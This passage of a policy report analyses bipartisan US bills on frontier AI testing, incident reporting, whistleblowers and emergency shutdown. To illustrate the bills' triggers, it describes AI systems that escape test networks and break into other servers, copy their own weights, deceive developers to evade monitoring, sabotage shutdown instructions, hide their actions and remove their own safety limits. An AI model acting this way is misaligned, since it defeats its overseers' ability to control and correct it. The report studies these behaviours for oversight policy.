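Three Republicans backed the 2023 version, Risch of Idaho, Blackburn, and John Thune of South Dakota (Office of Senator Ben Ray Luján, *Luján, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems*). Only Blackburn and Risch were on the new bill at introduction (U.S. Senate, *S. 1633*, 2025). Thune had become majority leader by then.

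Local interests probably explain some of this support. Risch, Blackburn, Luján and Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin jointly lead the Senate's National Labs Caucus, and each represents a state with a major Energy Department laboratory. A senator could sign on to the TEST AI Act to bring work to those laboratories without having strong views on frontier risk.

Under the VET AI Act (S.2615), NIST would write voluntary guidelines for independent firms that check how AI companies develop and test their systems. The guidelines would give these firms a common method, but AI companies would not have to hire them. Hickenlooper introduced the bill in July 2025 with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, after an earlier version had passed the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk.

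Young cosponsored the VET AI Act on February 26, 2026 (GovInfo, 2025). Hickenlooper cosponsored Young's own bill the same day, so Young's cosponsorship may partly reflect an exchange of support.

| Bill | Republicans who signed | Date of list |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S.4178) | Young, Blackburn, Wicker, Rounds | End of 118th Congress |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S.3952) | Young, Blackburn | September 3, 2026 |
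| TEST AI Act, 118th Congress | Thune, Risch, Blackburn | Introduction, 2023 |
| TEST AI Act (S.1633) | Blackburn, Risch | Introduction, May 7, 2025 |
| VET AI Act (S.2615) | Capito, Young | February 27, 2026 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497) | Obernolte, Lucas | Introduction, September 9, 2024 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Obernolte, Babin, Mann, Franklin | Introduction, June 18, 2026 |

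The five Senate bills in the table have 13 Republican signatures from seven senators. Blackburn and Young account for seven of the 13.

### The June 2026 markup

The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills on June 25, 2026, and its *Full Committee Markup* lists the recorded vote on each. Three of them meet the inclusion test because they cover evaluating advanced models or reporting about them, though they also apply to less capable models.

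| Bill | What it would do | Vote | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Write the testing center into law | 29–0 | Yes |
| READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461) | Develop voluntary templates for documenting models | 35–0 | Yes |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Set up voluntary reporting and a national database of AI flaws | 29–0 | Yes |
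| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341) | Prepare federal data for AI training | 29–0 | No |
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Give researchers computing power and data | 29–0 | No |
| NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) | Fund scholarships and training | 33–0 | No |
| LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) | Support AI literacy in schools | 34–1 | No |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | Develop standards for identifying AI-generated content | 35–0 | No |
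| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | Train people to build and evaluate AI | 35–0 | No |
| Data center energy bill (H.R. 9372) | Improve measurement of energy and water use | 34–1 | No |

The Workforce for AI Trust Act is the most borderline case. It mainly pays for fellowships and training, but the committee added support for independent testing.

Obernolte is the only Republican sponsor among the three bills that count. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, sponsored the READ AI Models Act, whose templates would let developers describe in a standard form how they built and tested a model. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists it among the bipartisan bills that Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan folded into a larger discussion draft. Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, amended the READ AI Models Act to keep foreign countries of concern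 out of the pilot program. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, offered the revised text of the flaw-reporting bill.

The only two votes against bills that day came from Republicans, and neither was on a frontier safety bill. Mike Kennedy of Utah opposed the school literacy bill and Webster opposed the data center bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

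Babin's control of the agenda may have helped produce such lopsided results. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the data center bill if she offered an amendment on how the centers affect nearby communities. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar complaint in a statement. Babin replied that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

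Democrats won changes to H.R. 9363. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, Foushee added research into how models reach their outputs, and George Whitesides of California added a requirement that the center track trends in autonomous AI research and development. Whitesides's change would bring the center's work closer to concerns about loss of control, since AI systems that improve other AI systems could become harder for people to supervise.

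Funding was the main unsettled question. The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, while Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts hired under special pay rules. Babin supported more money but wanted to settle the amount later, without endangering the bill.

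PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed H.R. 9363 as in committee on August 26. Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill with binding duties, on July 23.

### Whether voluntary programs drew more Republicans

Senator Shelley Moore Capito gave the most direct evidence that voluntary measures attract Republicans. In her office's statement, *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, she praised the VET AI Act for offering voluntary guidelines that would help the systems whose developers adopted them.

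The sponsor lists offer weaker support for that explanation. In the 119th Congress, Young's bill, the TEST AI Act and the VET AI Act each had two Republican sponsors or cosponsors on the dates in the table, as did Hawley's mandatory bill. In the 118th, the Future of AI Innovation Act had four, the TEST AI Act three and Romney's bill two, but Romney had only 15 days to collect cosponsors. In the House, the FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), one more than H.R. 9363 had from both parties combined.

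Of the seven Republican senators who sponsored or cosponsored voluntary bills, only Blackburn also backed Romney's or Hawley's bill. The other six may have been unwilling to support mandatory review, though they also had more voluntary bills to choose from.

Voluntary bills have a much clearer advantage in committee. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and the VET AI Act in the 118th Congress, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's center in both Congresses. Because these bills impose no duties, companies have little reason to fight them and committee chairmen have little reason to hold them back. By 2026, such bills also fit White House policy. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin linked H.R. 9363 to the cybersecurity aims of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Earlier that month, Trump had issued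 an executive order asking for early access to AI models, FedScoop reported.

### Whether dropping "safety" changed who signed

The two Future of AI Innovation Acts offer the best comparison, because the 2024 bill named its body the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" and the 2026 bill used the administration's new name. Young and Blackburn signed both on the day they were introduced. Wicker and Rounds joined the 2024 bill but had not joined the 2026 bill by September 2026. The new name therefore brought no visible gain in Republican signatures. It probably did not drive anyone away either, since the TEST AI Act also lost a Republican between Congresses without changing its name.

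The House offers a poorer test because the name of Obernolte's center did not include "safety" even in 2024, before Republican support for it grew. The word was in the 2024 bill's official title but is not in the title of H.R. 9363. Obernolte seems not to have objected to the word, since the American Leadership in AI Act, which he joined two months before introducing H.R. 9363, still gives the center a role in evaluating the ["security, and safety"](Bill Sponsor) of AI systems.

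## Bills requiring disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection

Disclosure bills require more of developers than a voluntary testing program does and less than a federal review before release. Developers still decide whether to release a model, but they must tell the public how they assess the risks and report incidents to the government.

Such a law usually starts with a risk framework, a document in which the developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and explains what it will do if it finds them. The developer might promise, for instance, that no model able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus will go on sale until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. The law can then penalize the company for breaking its published promise. An outside auditor checks the company's records to see whether it kept its word. The company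 must also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within a fixed number of hours or days. Because the company could hide an incident from both the auditor and the government, the law may also forbid it to punish employees who speak up.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Republicans in Congress were sponsoring AI disclosure bills well before those laws existed.

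### The Thune–Klobuchar act

John Thune introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S.3312) on November 15, 2023, with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar as his main partner. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) lists two more Republicans that day, Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, along with Democrats John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján. All six sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle the bill. By May 2024, ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* listed seven cosponsors, three of them Republicans, for a total of four Republican sponsors including Thune.

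The bill sorted AI systems by how people used them. A "high-impact" system was one that helped make decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, credit or health care, and a company deploying one would have to send the Commerce Department a report on it. A "critical-impact" system was one used for purposes such as running critical infrastructure. Its developer would have to assess the risks and certify that the system met federal testing standards.

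The company would do the certifying itself. Thune and Klobuchar argued that this would create fewer government bottlenecks than licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI*. Self-certification would be faster, but an official would learn of a false certificate only by checking it afterward.

Sorting systems by use also fits frontier risk badly. S.3312 would have required a report on a simple program that screened loan applicants, but a far more capable chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent might have escaped the main duties if nobody used it for a listed purpose. The bill is therefore a borderline case, but this report counts it because its testing and reporting duties would have covered the most capable models whenever companies put them to listed uses. The launch statement, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues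 in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2023), presented the bill as a way to boost innovation and strengthen accountability rather than as a security measure.

The Commerce Committee approved S.3312 and reported it to the Senate on December 18, 2024, according to The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. The bill was placed on the Senate's calendar but had not received a floor vote when the Congress ended 16 days later.

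### The Great American AI Act draft

The next major disclosure proposal with Republican backing was the Great American AI Act, which came from the House and dealt directly with frontier models. Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, four colleagues signed on to the release: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. Their support is not included in the count because the text was only a draft.

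The 269-page draft included a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act's text on CAISI, according to DLA Piper. It also covered subjects well beyond safety, including AI literacy, fraud penalties and 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Its frontier provisions borrowed heavily from the states. Developers would have to publish frameworks and model reports, and notify CAISI of critical safety incidents within 15 days, the same deadline as California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

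The draft differed from the state laws mainly in its treatment of auditors. A large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private firm licensed by CAISI, to examine it every six months. The firm would check whether the developer had followed the law and whether its safeguards were good enough. No official could veto a release. Zweifel-Keegan observed that the system relied on private audits after training, but that it would have seemed out of step with Republican policy only weeks earlier. In March the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. The draft avoided doing so, at least formally, by giving the work to an existing center, along with $100 million a year.

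Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), published the day the plan was released, reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six members introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill. The bill, H.R. 9925, is called the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

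The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers, with more duties at each tier. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report covering the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments made under the company's framework. It must also report critical safety incidents.

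A frontier developer is "large" if it also took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large developer must publish and follow a risk framework that explains how it secures its model weights, which test results would signal a catastrophic risk, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company must check whether it has followed the framework. The company must also register with the Commerce Department, disclose its main owners, and summarize every three months the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

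The top tier, "very large", covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies must retain a licensed verifier, which reports on them at least every six months. The verifier must judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate, whereas an ordinary auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

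A company moves up a tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $8 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would not need a framework, and its model reports might contain nothing about catastrophic risk, because they cover only assessments made under a framework.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power, some dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

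### What counts as dangerous

The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is the same as California's. The model must contribute materially to the harm by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

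The bar for a critical safety incident is much lower. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts too, even if nobody is harmed. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

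Verifiers would have to decide whether a company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, so a verifier who expected $2 billion in benefits could find the risk acceptable. The bill requires verifiers to consider both the probability and size of the potential harm, but it doesn't specify how to estimate either for an event that has never happened, or who has to receive the benefits. A company with a very profitable model could pass more easily than one with a safer but less useful model.

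The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. An injured person could win only by proving willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. This protection makes it easier to find firms willing to verify models, since few insurers would cover a catastrophe, but it also removes a strong reason to be careful. The bill relies on licensing to keep verifiers careful instead. The government must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the warning.

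### What changed from the draft

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Revenue needed before any duty applies | Over $50 million | None |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Large developers | Very large developers only |
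| Does deceiving the developer count as an incident? | No | Yes, if it shows higher catastrophic risk |
| Registration of owners | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Power to stop a model | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

Cybersecurity Dive is the source for the draft's $500 million threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum is the source for most other details of the draft. The changes in the table generally made the bill stricter than the draft, except that the bill narrowed the use of licensed verifiers and dropped whistleblower protection. Franklin and Houchin, who had endorsed the draft in June, put their names to the stricter bill in July. The bill also included some smaller concessions to industry. For example, it counts deaths or damage as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident, a condition the draft did not have.

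The bill also moves the work from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without the Senate confirmation that Romney's bill required. The FRONTIER Act drops the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI and authorizes no money in its place. Its fees on large developers would cover only the cost of registering them.

The biggest addition is an emergency power that lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and rule. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Orders also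 cover modified versions of the model unless the secretary decides otherwise.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than Romney's or Hawley's bill to letting the government stop a model for resisting human control. Its definition of catastrophe includes evading control as one of the causes, so the secretary could act against a model that did this if it were likely to cause damage on that scale. The secretary could also act against a model that a company uses only internally, which Romney's limits on deployment would not have covered. But the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to act faster or on weaker evidence would have less freedom than before.

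Breaking the reporting or auditing rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that barely met the spending threshold for "very large" would be spending about $9 million a day on AI, so it might treat a single fine of that size as a business expense. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully could face up to 10 years in prison.

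### When a model escapes its test environment

Houchin cited a recent incident as a reason for the bill, saying in the launch statement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

Suppose a very large developer is testing a new model's hacking skills on a sealed network. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, staff discover that the model found a flaw in the network, reached the internet and broke into another company's server.

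They would first have to decide whether this was a critical safety incident. Loss of control fits best, but the bill doesn't define the term. If an engineer cut the model off within seconds, the developer could argue that it never lost control, but that would be hard to sustain once the model had entered someone else's server. The rule on deception might not apply, since a test of hacking skills could count as one designed to provoke such behavior. The loss-of-control rule, however, has no exception for tests. If the model had also copied its own weights to the server, the developer would probably have a second reason to report.

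| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Developer, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Send a confidential report to the under secretary |
| 72 hours after finding that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier | Refer the case to the commerce secretary for a possible emergency order |
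| 7 days after finding that its earlier approval no longer holds | Verifier | Send a supplemental report to the under secretary and the developer |
| 7 days after receiving that report | Developer | Tell the verifier what it will fix |
| 21 days after receiving that report | Developer | Send the under secretary its response and the verifier's opinion of the fixes |

A developer in either of the lower tiers would face only the first two deadlines. Both are counted from when the developer learns of the escape, rather than from when it happens. The deadline for the Thursday report is counted from when the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring could notice weeks late and still report on time.

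Another flaw in the wording is that the 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. If the model had entered a hospital's network and endangered patients, the developer might claim that it had to tell only the police, and the Commerce Department could learn of the most dangerous incidents last.

The report would only have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model, although the under secretary could require more by regulation. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive these reports would also get them and could sue over violations. The developer would not have to tell the company whose server the model had entered. Congress would get only anonymized totals, in annual reports starting by January 1, 2028.

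The under secretary could order an extra assessment, but an escape alone would not justify an emergency order. Breaking into one server would probably not justify one either, unless the model was also likely to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

If the developer did not report the escape by Thursday morning, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day after that. An engineer who knew about the escape could report it through the same confidential channel, which members of the public can also use, but the bill would not stop the company from firing the engineer for doing so.

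### The Republicans behind the FRONTIER Act

The three Republicans gave somewhat different reasons for the bill in the launch statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules and keeping the United States in the lead. Franklin mostly praised the bill's limits, saying it would leave startups alone and regulate only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Houchin came closest to a security argument, saying the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries.

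None of them made national security the main reason for the bill, so the bill doesn't count as security-framed. The statement put as much weight on a single national standard, which would override state laws on the same subjects.

Three Republicans and three Democrats backed both the draft and the bill, an even split that looks deliberate. No other Republican had joined by the day the bill was introduced, even though the draft had been public for seven weeks. Houchin and Obernolte both sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has a central role in technology law, so the bill had some support there.

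In a September 2026 letter to Thune and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety advocates argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They called for such standards and for mandatory, independent audits. The signers included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

The FRONTIER Act meets part of that demand by making audits mandatory for large companies and letting the under secretary set minimum requirements for their frameworks. But each developer would still choose the risk thresholds in its framework, and outside an emergency, no official could block a model that exceeded them. The advocates are right that such a law would mostly show the government what companies were doing. That could still be quite useful, because Congress would find it hard to write sensible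 standards without a record of incidents.

By December the White House was pursuing outside audits without legislation. Its AI task force, the SI Force, set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Mandatory audits are therefore less of a break with Republican policy than they were in March, though a later president could drop this requirement far more easily than one set by statute.

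### Protection for whistleblowers

The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum compared this with the California and Illinois laws, which also require frontier developers to tell employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

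Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has written whistleblower laws for decades, had already proposed broader protection in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792), which he introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect a person who warned of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Congress has passed so few laws on frontier AI that an engineer who believed a model was about to escape might have no violation to report. Workers who lost their jobs could complain to the Labor Department and, if it took too long, go to federal court. Employers could not make workers sign these rights away.

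Republicans Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn cosponsored Grassley's bill at introduction, as did Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Obernolte and California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. This report counts both bills because they protect people who report dangerous models, though they also cover ordinary AI systems. Grassley's sponsorship probably reflects his long interest in whistleblowers as much as any view about AI, while Hawley and Blackburn later backed mandatory testing.

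Obernolte's name is on the companion bill, which makes a principled objection a less likely reason for leaving whistleblower protections out of the FRONTIER Act. They may have been left out because they could advance separately in a bill that already existed. But if the FRONTIER Act passed alone, the government would have a channel for warnings from inside AI companies and no way to protect the people who used it.

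### Other reporting and transparency bills

Republicans also joined lighter incident-reporting bills. In 2024, North Carolina Democrat Deborah Ross introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) with Obernolte as a cosponsor. It would have had NIST add AI weaknesses to the national database that security experts use to track software flaws, and look into voluntary tracking of AI incidents. The flaw-reporting bill that the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 was based on the same idea. Reporting was voluntary under both bills, so neither would have required a developer to disclose that its model had escaped.

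The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require some disclosures, mostly about data. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, co-led the bill, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, was among its backers. Bill Sponsor's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* dates it to March 26, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission would decide what developers of high-impact models must disclose to it and the public. For these disclosures, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) listed a summary of the training data, how the company trained the model, and whether it collected users' data. This report counts the bill because it would require reporting about advanced models. However, the bill would help artists who want to know whether a company trained on their work more directly than people worried about a catastrophe, so Lawler's support is weak evidence of interest in frontier safety.

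Republican senators Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma joined Coons and Schatz on a transparency bill in September 2026. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, September 24, 2026).

The same four senators had written to eight AI companies in December 2025 after reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In the letter, which the Office of Sen. Katie Britt published, they called reports on AI models "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels" and asked companies to disclose new developments in security and user safety. Those reports often include the results of tests for dangerous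 capabilities, so a bill that made them compulsory could help with frontier risk too. It is uncertain whether such a bill belongs in this count, which covers measures that make developers disclose what their most advanced models can do but excludes those limited to what chatbots do to their users. Britt and Lankford seem to have come to the subject through concern about child safety.

### The SAFE AI Act

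On November 19, 2026, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy joined Jacobs and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer in releasing an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The proposal included safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier laboratories, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

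In support of the bill, Maloy said the companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Maloy also liked that the bill would have outsiders check the companies' work and leave Utah free to write its own safeguards.

The full text, which Targeted News Service dates to December 2, goes much further than that description suggests. Hashim and colleagues called it the strongest of three serious frontier AI proposals at the time. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

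The draft is also the first to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI could require a company to set limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on the resources used to develop them, and then enforce those limits. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues said would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could fully automate its research as long as it reported the risks and its verifier found them acceptable.

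Under the draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues considered this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI was advancing so quickly.

Maloy was the only Republican who formally backed any of the three proposals. California Democrat Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model, had no Republican backer, and Obernolte had not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act. One Republican outside the party's leadership can't get a bill passed alone, but Maloy's support shows that one House Republican would publicly endorse stronger federal powers than Romney or Hawley had proposed.

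As of December 4, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, so Maloy's support does not yet count as sponsorship. About a month remained to introduce the bill in the 119th Congress. Beyer said in November that the three were still seeking expert advice and working with the committees that would handle it.

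## Bills on emergency shutdown, biological weapons and nuclear command

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft include emergency powers among many other provisions. Several shorter bills each deal with one kind of disaster: a model its operators cannot stop, a biological weapon made with AI's help, a nuclear launch without a human decision, or a foreign government's theft of an advanced model. Most would have an agency study the danger or write guidance. The AI Kill Switch Act would go further and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to turn its system off.

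### Companies and systems covered by the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu introduced the act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cosponsored it. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

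The U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

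A dollar threshold allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. Suppose it costs $2 an hour to rent a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours of chip time and about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the 10^26 in Romney's and Hawley's bills. If the price halved, a model could use twice as many operations and still stay below the dollar threshold. The homeland security secretary could correct for this, because the bill requires new definitions, which could be wider or narrower, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department can raise the thresholds but not lower them.

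The revenue condition could exclude new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading its developer might have no duties for it until January 2028. The secretary could close this gap by treating a company's successive models as one system.

The bill is also poorly suited to openly released models. A developer that only posted its weights for download might not count as offering a hosted service, and it could not switch off the copies on other people's computers. Under the bill, the secretary must consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but the bill provides no way to stop a model that people have already downloaded.

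### The required off switch

Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to issue a rule written by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running a model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely.

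*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the statement launching the bill, described a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, but the bill requires the secretary only to consider such a response. The possible steps include running a model more slowly, disabling one dangerous ability, and moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version. These steps could matter a great deal if a hospital or power company depended on the model. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

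CISA would have 90 days to write the mandatory rule and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build their off switches before they had official advice on how to build them.

The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late report or a faulty log. But if a software bug stopped the off switch from working in an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix it without penalty.

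### What would trigger a shutdown order

The secretary could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds.

| Covered incident | Example | Must serious harm come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one | A model rewrites the program meant to stop it | No |
| Unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | An agent controlling a chemical plant opens the wrong valves | Yes |
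| A system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms | A model deletes the record of what it has done | No |
| A loss-of-control scenario | An agent removes its own safety restrictions to finish a task faster | No |

An employee or hacker who blocked the shutdown instruction would also trigger the first kind, even if the AI system itself did not resist.

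Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described a loss-of-control scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's definition is wider and covers any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing. Its listed examples, such as a model getting unauthorized access to its own weights, are not exhaustive. A shopping assistant that steered customers toward expensive products against its instructions might qualify. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

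The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has a much higher bar for harm than Lieu's bill, because the commerce secretary must find an imminent risk of a catastrophe. But the secretary could act before anything had gone wrong. If officials learned that terrorists were using a model to design a weapon, the commerce secretary might be able to restrict the model at once. Under Lieu's bill, the homeland security secretary would probably have to wait, since the model would be doing what its users asked and nobody would have died yet. If a model hid harmless activity from its monitors, the homeland security secretary might be able to act, but the commerce secretary probably could not.

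According to the launch statement, the bill addresses two recent incidents, but probably neither would have triggered an order. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking skills, and covered incidents must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the agent also used a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to others. The department could reasonably argue that the test was no longer in a controlled environment once the agent reached another company's servers, but a company facing a shutdown would contest this.

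In the other incident, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The controls applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

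In their statement, Lieu and Moran called this an awkward use of an export law. They had a point, because the government had in effect shut down a model with a law meant for something else. But the incident is hard to fit into any of the bill's four categories, because the researchers had bypassed the safeguards and the model had then done as they asked. So even under the bill, the Commerce Department might still have had to use the export law.

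### Orders, appeals and fines
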